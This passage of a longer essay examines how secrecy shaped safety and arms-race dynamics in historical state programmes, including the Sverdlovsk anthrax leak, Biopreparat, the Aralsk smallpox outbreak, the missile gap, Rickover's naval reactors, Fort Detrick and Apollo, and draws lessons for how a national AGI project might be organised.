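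The army could have warned doctors without admitting that it made weapons. Officials at the base later said they had been working on a vaccine in 1979, and they could have used the same story to explain an accident. As with the Green Run at Hanford, the people in charge hid the hazard along with the military secret.

Secrecy probably also made the accident more likely. The city's residents couldn't object to an anthrax plant they didn't know about, and workers who worried about its filters had no independent inspector to tell. After the leak, there was no such inspector to demand changes either. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had the production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories moved to another region.

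Doctors in other countries lost useful evidence, as they did after Mayak. Before Meselson's team published its results, the standard estimate, based on very few cases, was that people fell ill two to six days after inhaling anthrax. The Sverdlovsk victims showed that illness could take about six weeks to appear, which affects how long exposed people need antibiotics.

The cover-up also damaged the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty had no inspectors, so the American and Soviet governments argued for more than a decade about what had happened. Chas Bartolome says the leak contributed to a crisis of faith in the treaty. The convention allows a country to lodge a formal complaint, but the United States never lodged one over Sverdlovsk.

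## Does secrecy calm or feed a race between states? Biopreparat and mistaken rivals

The Sverdlovsk plant was part of a Soviet biological weapons programme that grew fastest after the government had promised to give such weapons up. The United States had already stopped making them, so the Soviet Union was racing a country that was no longer competing. This matters for centralization because merging the American AI labs would end the competition between them but, in a possibility Forethought raises, might intensify competition with China. That effect could depend heavily on how much each government can see of the other's work.

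### The treaty and Biopreparat

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced, in a speech excerpted in the documentary *The Living Weapon*, that the United States "will renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons". Over the next three years the country destroyed its agents and munitions in front of American and foreign journalists.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and ratified in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Earlier international law had banned only their use in war. But the convention set no numerical limit on the microbes a country could keep for defensive research, so without inspectors a government could call almost any laboratory defensive. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, write that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee,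 ordered a large expansion of the country's biological weapons programme shortly after agreeing to sign.

The expanded programme had a military and a civilian side. A new Ministry of Defence directorate, under General Yefim Smirnov, ran the army's institutes and test site. Biopreparat, with about 40 facilities, was the civilian side but reported to the same directorate. It could hide within the large Soviet industry that made medicines and food supplements from microbes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, some of which belonged to the health and agriculture ministries. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

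Biopreparat's main scientific task was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that because the treaty made the programme illegal, it was even more highly classified than the nuclear one. Even Biopreparat's managers didn't have the clearance to learn how the army planned to use what they made.

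### Fear or opportunity

The programme had been doing badly in the late 1960s. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular biology. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, said military commanders had considered closing the programme.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped to save the Soviet biological weapons programme. He wanted money for modern biology and argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new weapons. His colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He may never have said this, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done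 more than anyone to persuade the leaders.

Soviet leaders also heard many reports that the United States was cheating. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States had moved its programme into universities and private companies. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. In a Soviet journal, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers probably took it more seriously than it deserved.

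Even a visit didn't reassure the Soviets. In August 1972 their health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that his tour was superficial.

American deception made the suspicion worse. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes the evidence for this in Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme. Although Nixon's government had publicly renounced biological weapons, American intelligence spread false stories that the United States was still secretly making them. Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production as a result.

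Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, took a more cynical view in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, in The New York Review of Books, quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "victims of our own gullibility". He came to believe that the most senior officials must have known the Americans had no serious programme after 1969, because Soviet intelligence was very good and had found no real evidence of one.

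Alibek was inferring this, since he wasn't cleared to know what the Politburo discussed. But Zilinskas partly agrees with him. He thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have seen evidence that the American programme was over, but may not have passed it on to the people making decisions. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the leaders deceived their scientists or were themselves deceived.

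Better evidence of American restraint might have stopped the Soviet leaders if they were afraid, but it would have encouraged them if they saw an opportunity, because a country that had given up biological weapons would be less prepared to defend itself against them. Zilinskas lists the chance to surprise the United States among the reasons for the programme. Many of the scientists he interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops along the border in 1969. No American disclosure would have removed that motive.

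Both explanations are probably right for different periods. The leaders decided to expand the programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, before the Americans had finished destroying their weapons, and suspicion was reasonable then. Honest suspicion is much less likely to have kept the programme going for another 20 years.

Historians also have to be careful with Alibek's factual claims. A critic told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that Alibek sometimes described things as done when he had only heard about them. Alibek described plans to put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such warhead ever entered service, according to a review of their book by Carus (2014). Leitenberg and Zilinskas's account also has gaps, because the Russian military archives remain closed and most of their witnesses came from the civilian side.

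### Smallpox in Aralsk

The programme's early leaders had good reason to take accidents seriously after 1937, when Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's main biological institute, caught plague while testing a vaccine. Unaware that he was infected, he travelled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. Once the accident had reached the capital, the Kremlin quickly moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. But later accidents happened far from the people in charge.

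The army's main test site was Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where it released microbes in the open air. The army relied on distance for safety, since the wind usually blew from the north and the mainland to the south was about 125 kilometres away.

In July 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, set out to study how irrigation was damaging the Aral Sea. A young fisheries scientist on board came down with a fever and a rash at about the time she returned to her family in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the northern shore. She recovered, but her nine-year-old brother caught the disease. Local doctors didn't recognise it as smallpox until late September, because the Soviet Union had not had a case in ten years. Ten people fell ill, and two babies and a 23-year-old woman died. None of the three had been vaccinated. The woman was probably the boy's teacher and had visited him at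 home.

Health workers then contained the outbreak by vaccinating nearly everyone in the city in less than two weeks, isolating hundreds of people and stopping almost all traffic in and out. But the government didn't report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, although international rules required it to, and the rest of the world learned about it only about 30 years later.

The official investigation suggested that the scientist had caught smallpox while ashore at one of the ship's ports. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, interviewed her by telephone in 2002, and she said only the men had been allowed ashore. Smallpox usually appears 11 to 15 days after infection. She remembered falling ill on 11 or 12 August, so she was probably infected around 30 July, when the ship seems to have been south of the island and therefore downwind. The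 official report put her illness on 6 August, but she would then probably have been infected before the first of the port visits it listed as possible sources.

In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a general who had been the country's chief sanitary physician, told a Moscow newspaper that the army had exploded 400 grams of a smallpox preparation on the island. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres, although the rules required a distance of 40, and that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had ordered him to say nothing more about it. Burgasov isn't a reliable witness. He wrongly claimed that everyone infected had died, and he had promoted the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk.

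Smallpox was still circulating in Afghanistan, so a natural source is possible, but the virus would have had to cross two Soviet republics without anyone there reporting a case. Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test was the likely cause, and the timing supports them, although no record of the test has come to light. Ten cases are too few to show that the strain was unusually infectious or resistant to the vaccine, as Zelicoff also suspects.

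Biopreparat had fatal accidents too. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who headed a division at Vector, its virus research centre in Siberia, pricked himself with a syringe of Marburg virus, which causes an often fatal fever. He died on 30 April. Around two years later a colleague caught the same strain and survived. Needle injuries also happen in open laboratories, so Ustinov's death alone doesn't show that Biopreparat was careless.

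The programme left hazardous waste behind. In 1988 the army shipped its stockpile of anthrax spores to Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, mixed them with bleach and buried them in 13 pits. The spores had clumped together, and some survived. Irrigation shrank the sea until the island joined the mainland in 2001, and scavengers went there looking for scrap metal. The next year the United States agreed to help Uzbekistan decontaminate the pits.

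### Exposure and failed inspections

American intelligence missed nearly all of this. Tucker and Zilinskas reviewed its assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found that analysts had no firm evidence of an offensive Soviet programme, let alone of the outbreak in Aralsk. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when its scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and told intelligence officers there about the work on smallpox. Alibek defected to the United States in October 1992 and told American officials much more.

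By then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme broke the treaty and had ordered it closed. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed an agreement to let Western officials visit Russian biological facilities. The Ministry of Defence resisted and never opened its three main biological institutes to them. Biopreparat's sites were converted to civilian work or dismantled over the following years, but nobody outside Russia can say what the military institutes kept.

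Inspectors would have struggled even with better access. Alibek told PBS that a country can keep production lines ready for an order instead of storing finished weapons. Inspectors might then find no stockpile.

In one respect, Soviet secrecy kept the race calm. The Americans didn't know they were behind, so they didn't resume making biological weapons. A supporter of a secret AGI project could take some comfort from this. But the calm depended on the Americans not suspecting the scale of the Soviet programme, and their ignorance left them unprepared for weapons that might have been used against them.

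### The German bomb

Secrecy had the opposite effect when a government knew that its rival might be building a weapon but couldn't tell how far it had got. When the Americans began work on an atomic bomb, Germany seemed likely to be ahead. Its chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and by April 1939 its war office had a secret nuclear project. In June 1942, however, the German leadership decided against a full programme to build a bomb, six months before President Roosevelt approved the full American programme.

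The Allies made little effort to find out whether they were still in a race. Ord is puzzled by how little they spied on the German project, especially since they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it with heavy water, a material for reactors. The Americans did not send teams ahead of their troops to look for German laboratories and scientists until after the invasion of France in June 1944.

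That autumn Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason, and security officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why. Secrecy therefore made it harder for the others to discuss whether the project still had a purpose, but it wasn't the only obstacle. Rotblat later recalled that many of them simply wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

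Defenders of the project can fairly reply that nobody in 1939 or 1941 could have known what Germany would decide in 1942, and that if Germany had built a bomb first, the consequences of having done nothing would have been enormous. This is a strong defence of starting the project, but it doesn't excuse the failure to keep checking. The case for racing depended on Germany being a serious rival, and the Americans were spending far more on the bomb than on finding out whether it still was.

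American secrecy also drew Soviet attention. By Ord's account, Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when prominent physicists and chemists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project. For the second printing, it removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down Hanford's first reactor. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

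### The missile gap

Twelve years later, the Soviet Union was hiding its weakness. In August 1957 it successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. American intelligence analysts came to predict that it would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. A force that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

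Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961, satellite photographs gave American analysts better evidence, and they concluded that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles ready for use, compared with about 40 for the United States.

Secrecy on both sides had prolonged the error. The Soviet government hid how few missiles it had, because its bluff depended on nobody counting them. In Washington, army and navy intelligence had doubted the high estimates, but the debate took place in classified reports that few outsiders could question. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation spent years working on how to deter a surprise attack by missiles that didn't exist. The corrected estimate was classified above top secret, so many people who had relied on the old figures didn't hear about it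 immediately.

Intelligence corrected this mistake much faster than it uncovered Biopreparat. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. But the correction didn't end the build-up. The air force and its suppliers already had plans and contracts, and the Soviet Union was building more missiles too. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles.

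A secret American AGI project would probably resemble the missile race more than the biological one. Chinese officials already know that American companies are trying to build AGI, and they would notice if the companies' leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site. But they would have to guess how close the project was to succeeding, and the missile gap suggests that people who fear a surprise attack tend to overestimate their rivals.

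### Secrecy as a brake

Secrecy can also slow a weapons programme. German physicists mismeasured the properties of graphite and decided that it wouldn't work in a reactor, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. British physicists made the same mistake and learned of it from the Americans, but no one told the Germans, who never found the error.

The American programme also lost time this way. In 1941 British scientists sent a report showing that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who then headed the American effort, filed it without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had answered.

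Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studies biological weapons, found that compartmentalization and poor management hampered Soviet weapons work in a similar way. Growing a microbe reliably in large quantities takes skills that are hard to write down and that scientists mostly learn by working alongside people who already have them. Compartmentalization separated people in different institutes, so a team could have the written instructions for a process and still struggle to repeat it.

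Her account fits what historians know of the finished weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two ways the Soviet Union could have delivered its biological agents: a small bomb, apparently based on a 1950s American design, and an aircraft sprayer. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme produced so little, and suspects that the closed archives contain evidence of more.

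Someone who wants AGI to arrive later might see this inefficiency as an advantage of a secret project. But it is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the project to have a large enough lead that it can give up some of it to be cautious. Secrecy slows a rival only if the secrets don't leak, but it slows the project's own researchers either way. The Manhattan Project's secrets did leak, and Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

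A slow programme isn't necessarily safe either. If the army caused the outbreak in Aralsk, it did so before Biopreparat began its work, and shortly after Soviet commanders had considered giving up their biological weapons because they thought them so unproductive.

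## Why some state programmes had much better safety records

Some secret state programmes have good safety records, so secrecy and state ownership are not enough to make a programme dangerous. The US Navy's reactor programme is the most useful example, because the Soviet navy built reactors for the same purpose and had a much worse safety record.

### Two nuclear navies

The first American nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955, and the first Soviet one followed in 1958. Both navies kept their reactor designs secret, and each was trying to outdo the other. Naval Reactors (2025), the office in charge of the American programme, counts more than 7,600 years of operation across all its reactors and has never reported a reactor accident. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) reviews 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian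 nuclear ships, ranging from small fires to sinkings. Together, these incidents killed 415 people.

| | United States | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience | More than 7,600 reactor-years | Roughly 5,000 ship-years by 2000, often with two reactors per ship |
| Serious reactor accidents in the navy | None reported | 10 |
| Deaths from reactor accidents | None reported | 35 |
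| Other deaths | At least 228, in the loss of two submarines | 380 |

The Soviet ship-years are an estimate from the size of the fleet, which had about 40 nuclear ships in the 1960s, 130 in the 1970s, 195 in the 1980s and 130 in the 1990s. The ten serious accidents are five in which a reactor lost its cooling and five in which a chain reaction ran out of control. If every ship had carried two reactors, which overstates the total, the Soviet navy had one such accident per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate the Americans should have had between seven and eight, and the chance of having none would be:

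e^(−7.6) ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000

Luck is therefore a poor explanation. Concealment is a better one, but it is still unlikely to explain the difference, because the US Navy could hardly have hidden half a dozen melted or exploded reactors for 70 years. The American figures do come from the programme itself, however, and NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, lists a US Navy reactor accident in 1954 with a question mark.

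The Soviet accidents often began with a known fault or a repeated mistake. In May 1968 the submarine K-27 needed impurities cleaned out of the liquid metal that cooled its reactors, but the navy overruled the crew's protests and ordered it to join an exercise. The impurities blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The *Database of radiological incidents and related events* in Johnston's Archive lists nine deaths and 83 injuries. The Americans had also tried liquid metal, in the submarine *Seawolf*, but they replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one after it developed leaks.

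In February 1965, shipyard workers who had just refuelled a Soviet submarine put the reactor's lid on slightly wrong and had to lift it again. The control rods, which hold back the chain reaction, were attached to the lid. A beam was supposed to stop the lid from rising too far, but the workers had set it too high, so the rods came out and the reactor started up. By one account, nobody understood what had happened, and some days later they lifted the lid and started the reactor again by the same mistake. In August 1985, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, another crew made the same mistake with the lid and the beam. The reactor exploded, throwing fuel out of the submarine and killing ten people.

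It isn't clear whether the workers at Chazhma Bay had heard of the earlier accident. The navy kept such records secret for decades. Alimov (2003) reports in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* that the journalist Grigory Pasko was still preparing to go to court for records of accidents between 1961 and 1985.

### How Rickover ran the American reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover led the American naval reactor programme from 1949 to 1982. His posts in both the Navy and the AEC put him in charge of the reactors from research to repair. Two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, he explained his methods to Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979). He insisted on having one identifiable person to blame for any failure, because sharing responsibility "really means that no one is responsible". He also warned against copying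 one part of his system alone, and recalled an admiral who had asked for one of his procedures and found that it solved nothing.

His engineers designed for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and they tested each type of plant on land before putting it in a ship. Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. When others pressed him to make submarines lighter by cutting the radiation shielding, he replied that removing 100 tons would make a typical submarine only 2 per cent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. He said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay.

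He could do this because he didn't answer to the admirals who wanted the ships. He told Congress that it and the AEC had supported him consistently for 30 years, while the Navy and the Department of Defense had not. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators looked for organisations that handled dangerous technology well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) singles out Naval Reactors for keeping control of technical requirements away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. The fleet operates the ships within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The director now serves for at least eight years, so a director who approves a shortcut is likely to still be in office if it fails.

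This was still a kind of self-regulation, since Rickover both built the reactors and judged whether they were safe. But the civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate committee of reactor experts also reviewed the safety of his ships. He also published yearly figures for the radioactivity his ships discharged and the doses his workers received. The programme still issues such reports, including one on occupational safety by Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026). So much of the evidence about harm was public, even though the designs were secret.

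His independence also made him hard to supervise, as it would any safety chief whom nobody can overrule. In 1985 the secretary of the navy censured him for accepting tens of thousands of dollars' worth of gifts from General Dynamics, which built the submarines.

The Army ran its own small reactors in the same years, under AEC oversight. On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were preparing to restart the SL-1 reactor in Idaho when one of them pulled the central control rod out too far by hand. The explosion killed all three. The reactor's design allowed a single rod to set off the chain reaction. The accident happened in a democracy, under the same agency that oversaw Rickover's reactors, so the political system can't fully explain his success.

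### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The rest of an American submarine didn't get the same care as the reactor. On 10 April 1963 *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best guess at the cause. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship, and 14 per cent were substandard. That rate implies more than 400 bad joints in all. One probably burst, and the spray short-circuited equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then seems to have blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

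The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and in June it created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that each submarine could keep the water out and recover from flooding. A submarine can't be certified without written proof of every relevant repair, even if the work was done well. The technical experts, the managers responsible for schedule and the safety auditors work in separate offices. Before 1963 the Navy had lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. Between then and Sullivan's testimony it lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and had not been certified.

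The Navy learned all this while telling the public little. It testified to Congress in 1963 and 1964, but released most of the inquiry's records only after a judge ordered it to in 2020. Secrecy towards outsiders didn't stop people inside from learning, because the Navy deliberately informed them. It changed the rules for every shipyard, and SUBSAFE staff still train every year on the loss of *Thresher* and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

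Success also made people in the SUBSAFE programme careless. A review in the mid-1980s found that they had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this by auditing itself, before another submarine sank.

### Fort Detrick's safety director

The American biological weapons programme had its main laboratories at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland, from 1943 to 1969. It was as secret as the Soviet plants and worked with some of the same diseases. Its safety record was poor at first, with more than 145 workers having confirmed laboratory infections between 1943 and 1950, according to *Pandora's Gamble* (2023). By 1969 the total was around 450, and three people had died, two of them from anthrax.

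Detrick had many infections for one site, but few deaths. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide count of 3,921 laboratory infections by 1976, about 4.4 per cent of them fatal. At Detrick, under 1 per cent were fatal. The comparison makes Detrick look somewhat better than it should, because its doctors looked hard for mild cases that an ordinary laboratory would have missed, and its workers received vaccines that few others could get.

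Arnold Wedum, a physician and Detrick's safety director, wrote an unusually frank classified report in July 1953, *Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (Wedum 1953). He attributed the fall in infections since their 1951 peak to new ventilated cabinets that kept the microbes away from the worker. In 1952, for the first time, everyone in one building worked with brucella bacteria for a full year without an infection. Anthrax was harder to contain, and he concluded that only a completely sealed cabinet with attached gloves for the worker to reach through would keep such a persistent microbe from contaminating people and the surroundings.

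He also complained that some supervisors passively resisted safety measures, and that the engineers had too few staff to install equipment that already existed. This left him with a "hard choice" between letting more employees fall ill and ordering the work to stop. He let some existing work continue if improvements were on the way, but refused any new hazardous operation that lacked adequate protection from the start.

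Wedum's safety methods spread beyond Detrick. From 1955 Detrick's safety staff held conferences with other laboratories, eventually including civilian ones, and Wedum published in open journals. The sealed cabinet became standard equipment for work with the most dangerous microbes, and the containment rules for genetic engineering after the Asilomar meeting drew on Detrick's methods. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) calls the Army a leader in setting requirements for containment laboratories. A secret programme can therefore produce safety knowledge that other laboratories use, if someone in it wants to share the methods and can do so without revealing weapons secrets.

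The programme took less care to protect people outside its laboratories. In 1950 the Navy sprayed *Serratia* bacteria, which it thought harmless, over San Francisco to study how a germ attack would spread. Several patients at a local hospital then developed *Serratia* infections and one died, though nobody has proved a link. The public learned of the test in 1976.

### Safe workers and secret patients

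The Manhattan Project was proud of its safety record at Hanford and Oak Ridge, where it counted 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945. This was a rate about 62 per cent below that of private industry, and the National Safety Council gave the project an award. The Nuclear Museum notes that 54 of the dead were construction workers, and that the project made the comparison with industry itself. The figures leave out Los Alamos, which had 24 fatal accidents by September 1946.

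Two of those 24 involved the same ball of plutonium. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around it by hand to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped one on top, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. Nine months after that accident, Louis Slotin was holding a metal shell just above the ball with the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then banned such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room a quarter of a mile away. Everyone at the laboratory who needed to know about Daghlian's death knew about it, so secrecy can't explain why the ban came only after a second death.

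The good figures continued under the AEC. *AEC's Safety Record* (Physics Today, 1952) reports that the agency had 3.67 injuries per million hours worked in 1951, compared with 9.30 for American industry as a whole in 1950. *AEC health and safety during first 32 years* counts 321 deaths in the AEC and the Manhattan Project together, of which only six had nuclear causes. But injury statistics count falls and burns and leave out cancers that appear 20 years later. Since 2001 the US government has paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical bills for sick nuclear weapons workers and their families.

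The project's researchers also injected hospital patients with radioactive material to find out how much plutonium a worker's body could safely hold. None of the patients could expect to benefit. ACHRE, the committee that also investigated the Green Run, found that 18 people received plutonium between 1945 and 1947, five received polonium and six received uranium. The first person to receive plutonium, Ebb Cade, was himself an Oak Ridge construction worker, who was in hospital after a car crash.

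In December 1946, just before the AEC took over, Hymer Friedell, the Manhattan Project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* describes how an AEC declassification officer stopped this in February 1947, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring. In April Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the AEC, told officials at Oak Ridge to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That month the AEC's general manager also ruled that such research needed some prospect of helping the patient, and that two doctors had to certify the patient's consent. The agency hid the earlier injections because they broke these better rules. It based its safety procedures for plutonium workers on the full results of the injections,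 which the public could not see until 1971.

### An outside board for the weapons plants

The AEC could do this because it owned the plants, set the safety standards, inspected itself and decided what was classified. After it was broken up, civilian power stations got a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in 1975, but the weapons plants went to the agency that became the Department of Energy, which continued to judge its own safety.

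The 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to the Energy Department's ageing reactors. One of them, at Hanford, used graphite and had no full containment building, like the reactor at Chernobyl. A National Academies panel recommended independent oversight in 1987, and in September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. The members and their staff have security clearances, so they can inspect secret work. The board publishes its recommendations unless they contain classified information, and the energy secretary has to respond to them publicly. If the board finds an imminent threat to public health, it also has to tell the president.

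Nobody can easily measure how much safer the board has made the plants, because the most worrying reactors had already shut down when it began work and the end of the Cold War soon cut production. But the department has treated the board as a real constraint. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the information its sites would give the board, and the next year Congress passed a law to protect the board's access.

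### Apollo and the limits of openness

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that if the United States wants a huge national AGI programme, it should copy Apollo, the civilian project that landed people on the Moon. By their estimate, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, but Apollo was public. They expect secrecy to make people distrust AI and to provoke a militarised race with China.

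Apollo's openness didn't prevent a disaster. On 27 January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. The capsule was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. Its hatch opened inwards and took more than a minute to undo. NASA wanted to reach the Moon before the end of the decade, and its engineers had grown used to testing with pure oxygen.

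Openness had more effect after the Apollo 1 fire. NASA investigated itself, but it published a report of about 3,000 pages within three months, and Congress questioned its managers in public. The hearings revealed an internal review from 1965 that had harshly criticised the company building the capsule. NASA then delayed its crewed flights until October 1968 while engineers redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the air used at launch. The Soviet Union had lost a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, in an oxygen fire in 1961 and hid it until 1986. NASA might not have learned much from his death even if it had known, though, because Americans had already had their own oxygen fires.

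Congress also created a panel to advise NASA on safety. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's safety offices got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA set up a new safety office in response to the explosion of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but the office had no direct authority. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no independent safety body able to halt a mission, and *Columbia* broke up the next year. NASA lost two crews, 14 people in all, in 135 shuttle flights. The shuttle was under far more public scrutiny than Rickover's reactors ever were.

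The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks Air Force rockets, including those that carry secret satellites, and certifies them for launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Some of that gap comes from differences between the rockets, but at least the secrecy of the payloads didn't make the launches less reliable.

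Apollo also posed a risk to the whole world. Scientists thought it very unlikely that the Moon had living microbes, but they couldn't rule it out, and any that spread on Earth might have been catastrophic. NASA worked with the public health and agriculture authorities on a plan to isolate the astronauts and their samples, using sealed cabinets like Detrick's. The original plan was to lift the closed capsule on to a ship, but NASA decided that this was too risky for the crew. When Apollo 11 splashed down in July 1969, a diver opened the hatch at sea and let the air out. In 2023 the historian Dagomar Degroot showed that the cabinets had leaked and that two dozen workers had to go into quarantine after exposure to lunar material.

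The Moon turned out to be lifeless, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. The plan had involved outside agencies from the start, and its main weaknesses weren't military secrets. But nobody was willing to delay the landing, or put the astronauts at greater risk, to guard against something as improbable as dangerous lunar microbes.

### What separates the good records from the bad

| Programme | Secret? | Outside review | Safety authority that could stop work | Record |
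|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | Designs, but not radiation figures | Yes, by civilian experts | Yes | No reported reactor accident |
| Soviet naval reactors | Yes | None known | No; commanders overruled crews | 10 serious accidents |
| Hanford, 1944–46 | Yes | No | No | Large releases of iodine |
| Fort Detrick | Yes | Little | Partly | Many infections, falling after 1951; three deaths |
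| Sverdlovsk | Yes | No | No | At least 66 deaths |
| Space shuttle | No | Yes, but only advisory | No | 14 deaths |

The best explanation for these records is whether a programme had a safety authority with the power to stop work. The political system matters, since none of the Soviet programmes covered here had such an authority, and the Soviet leadership seldom let a legislature or newspaper protect one. But it can't explain why Rickover's reactors and SL-1 had such different records under the same American government. Outside reviewers without the power to stop work did little to make the shuttle safer. Secrecy doesn't reliably predict how often things went wrong inside a programme, since Naval Reactors was more secretive than NASA and had a better safety record.

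This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases, and because it's easy to judge that an organisation had strong safety authority after seeing that it had no accidents. Rickover also had advantages that a new kind of project would lack, such as land prototypes and thousands of reactor-years in which to find small faults. Hanford cut its releases after 1945 although no one could overrule its managers.

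Secrecy is a much better predictor of what happened to people outside the programme. Rickover protected sailors and Wedum protected laboratory workers, and both had the information and standing to do it. The patients whom doctors injected with plutonium and the residents of San Francisco had no such protector, and they couldn't ask for one because they didn't know what the government was doing to them.

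## How competitive civilian industries compare

Companies can also hide dangers from people who live nearby, and in a competitive market they may rush more than a government would. The bad safety record of secret state programmes therefore supports private AGI development only if private industries have handled comparable dangers better.

### Why the comparison is hard

Secret weapons programmes have no common unit of output. Analysts can divide an airline's deaths by the miles it flew, or a power company's accidents by the years its reactors ran. But Hanford made plutonium and the Sverdlovsk plant made anthrax, and nobody can say how many miles flown or reactor-years either output is equivalent to.

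The best-known cases are famous because they went wrong. Most people have heard of Bhopal, but few could name another pesticide factory. Counting famous disasters is therefore a poor way to estimate how often civilian industries or secret weapons programmes have them.

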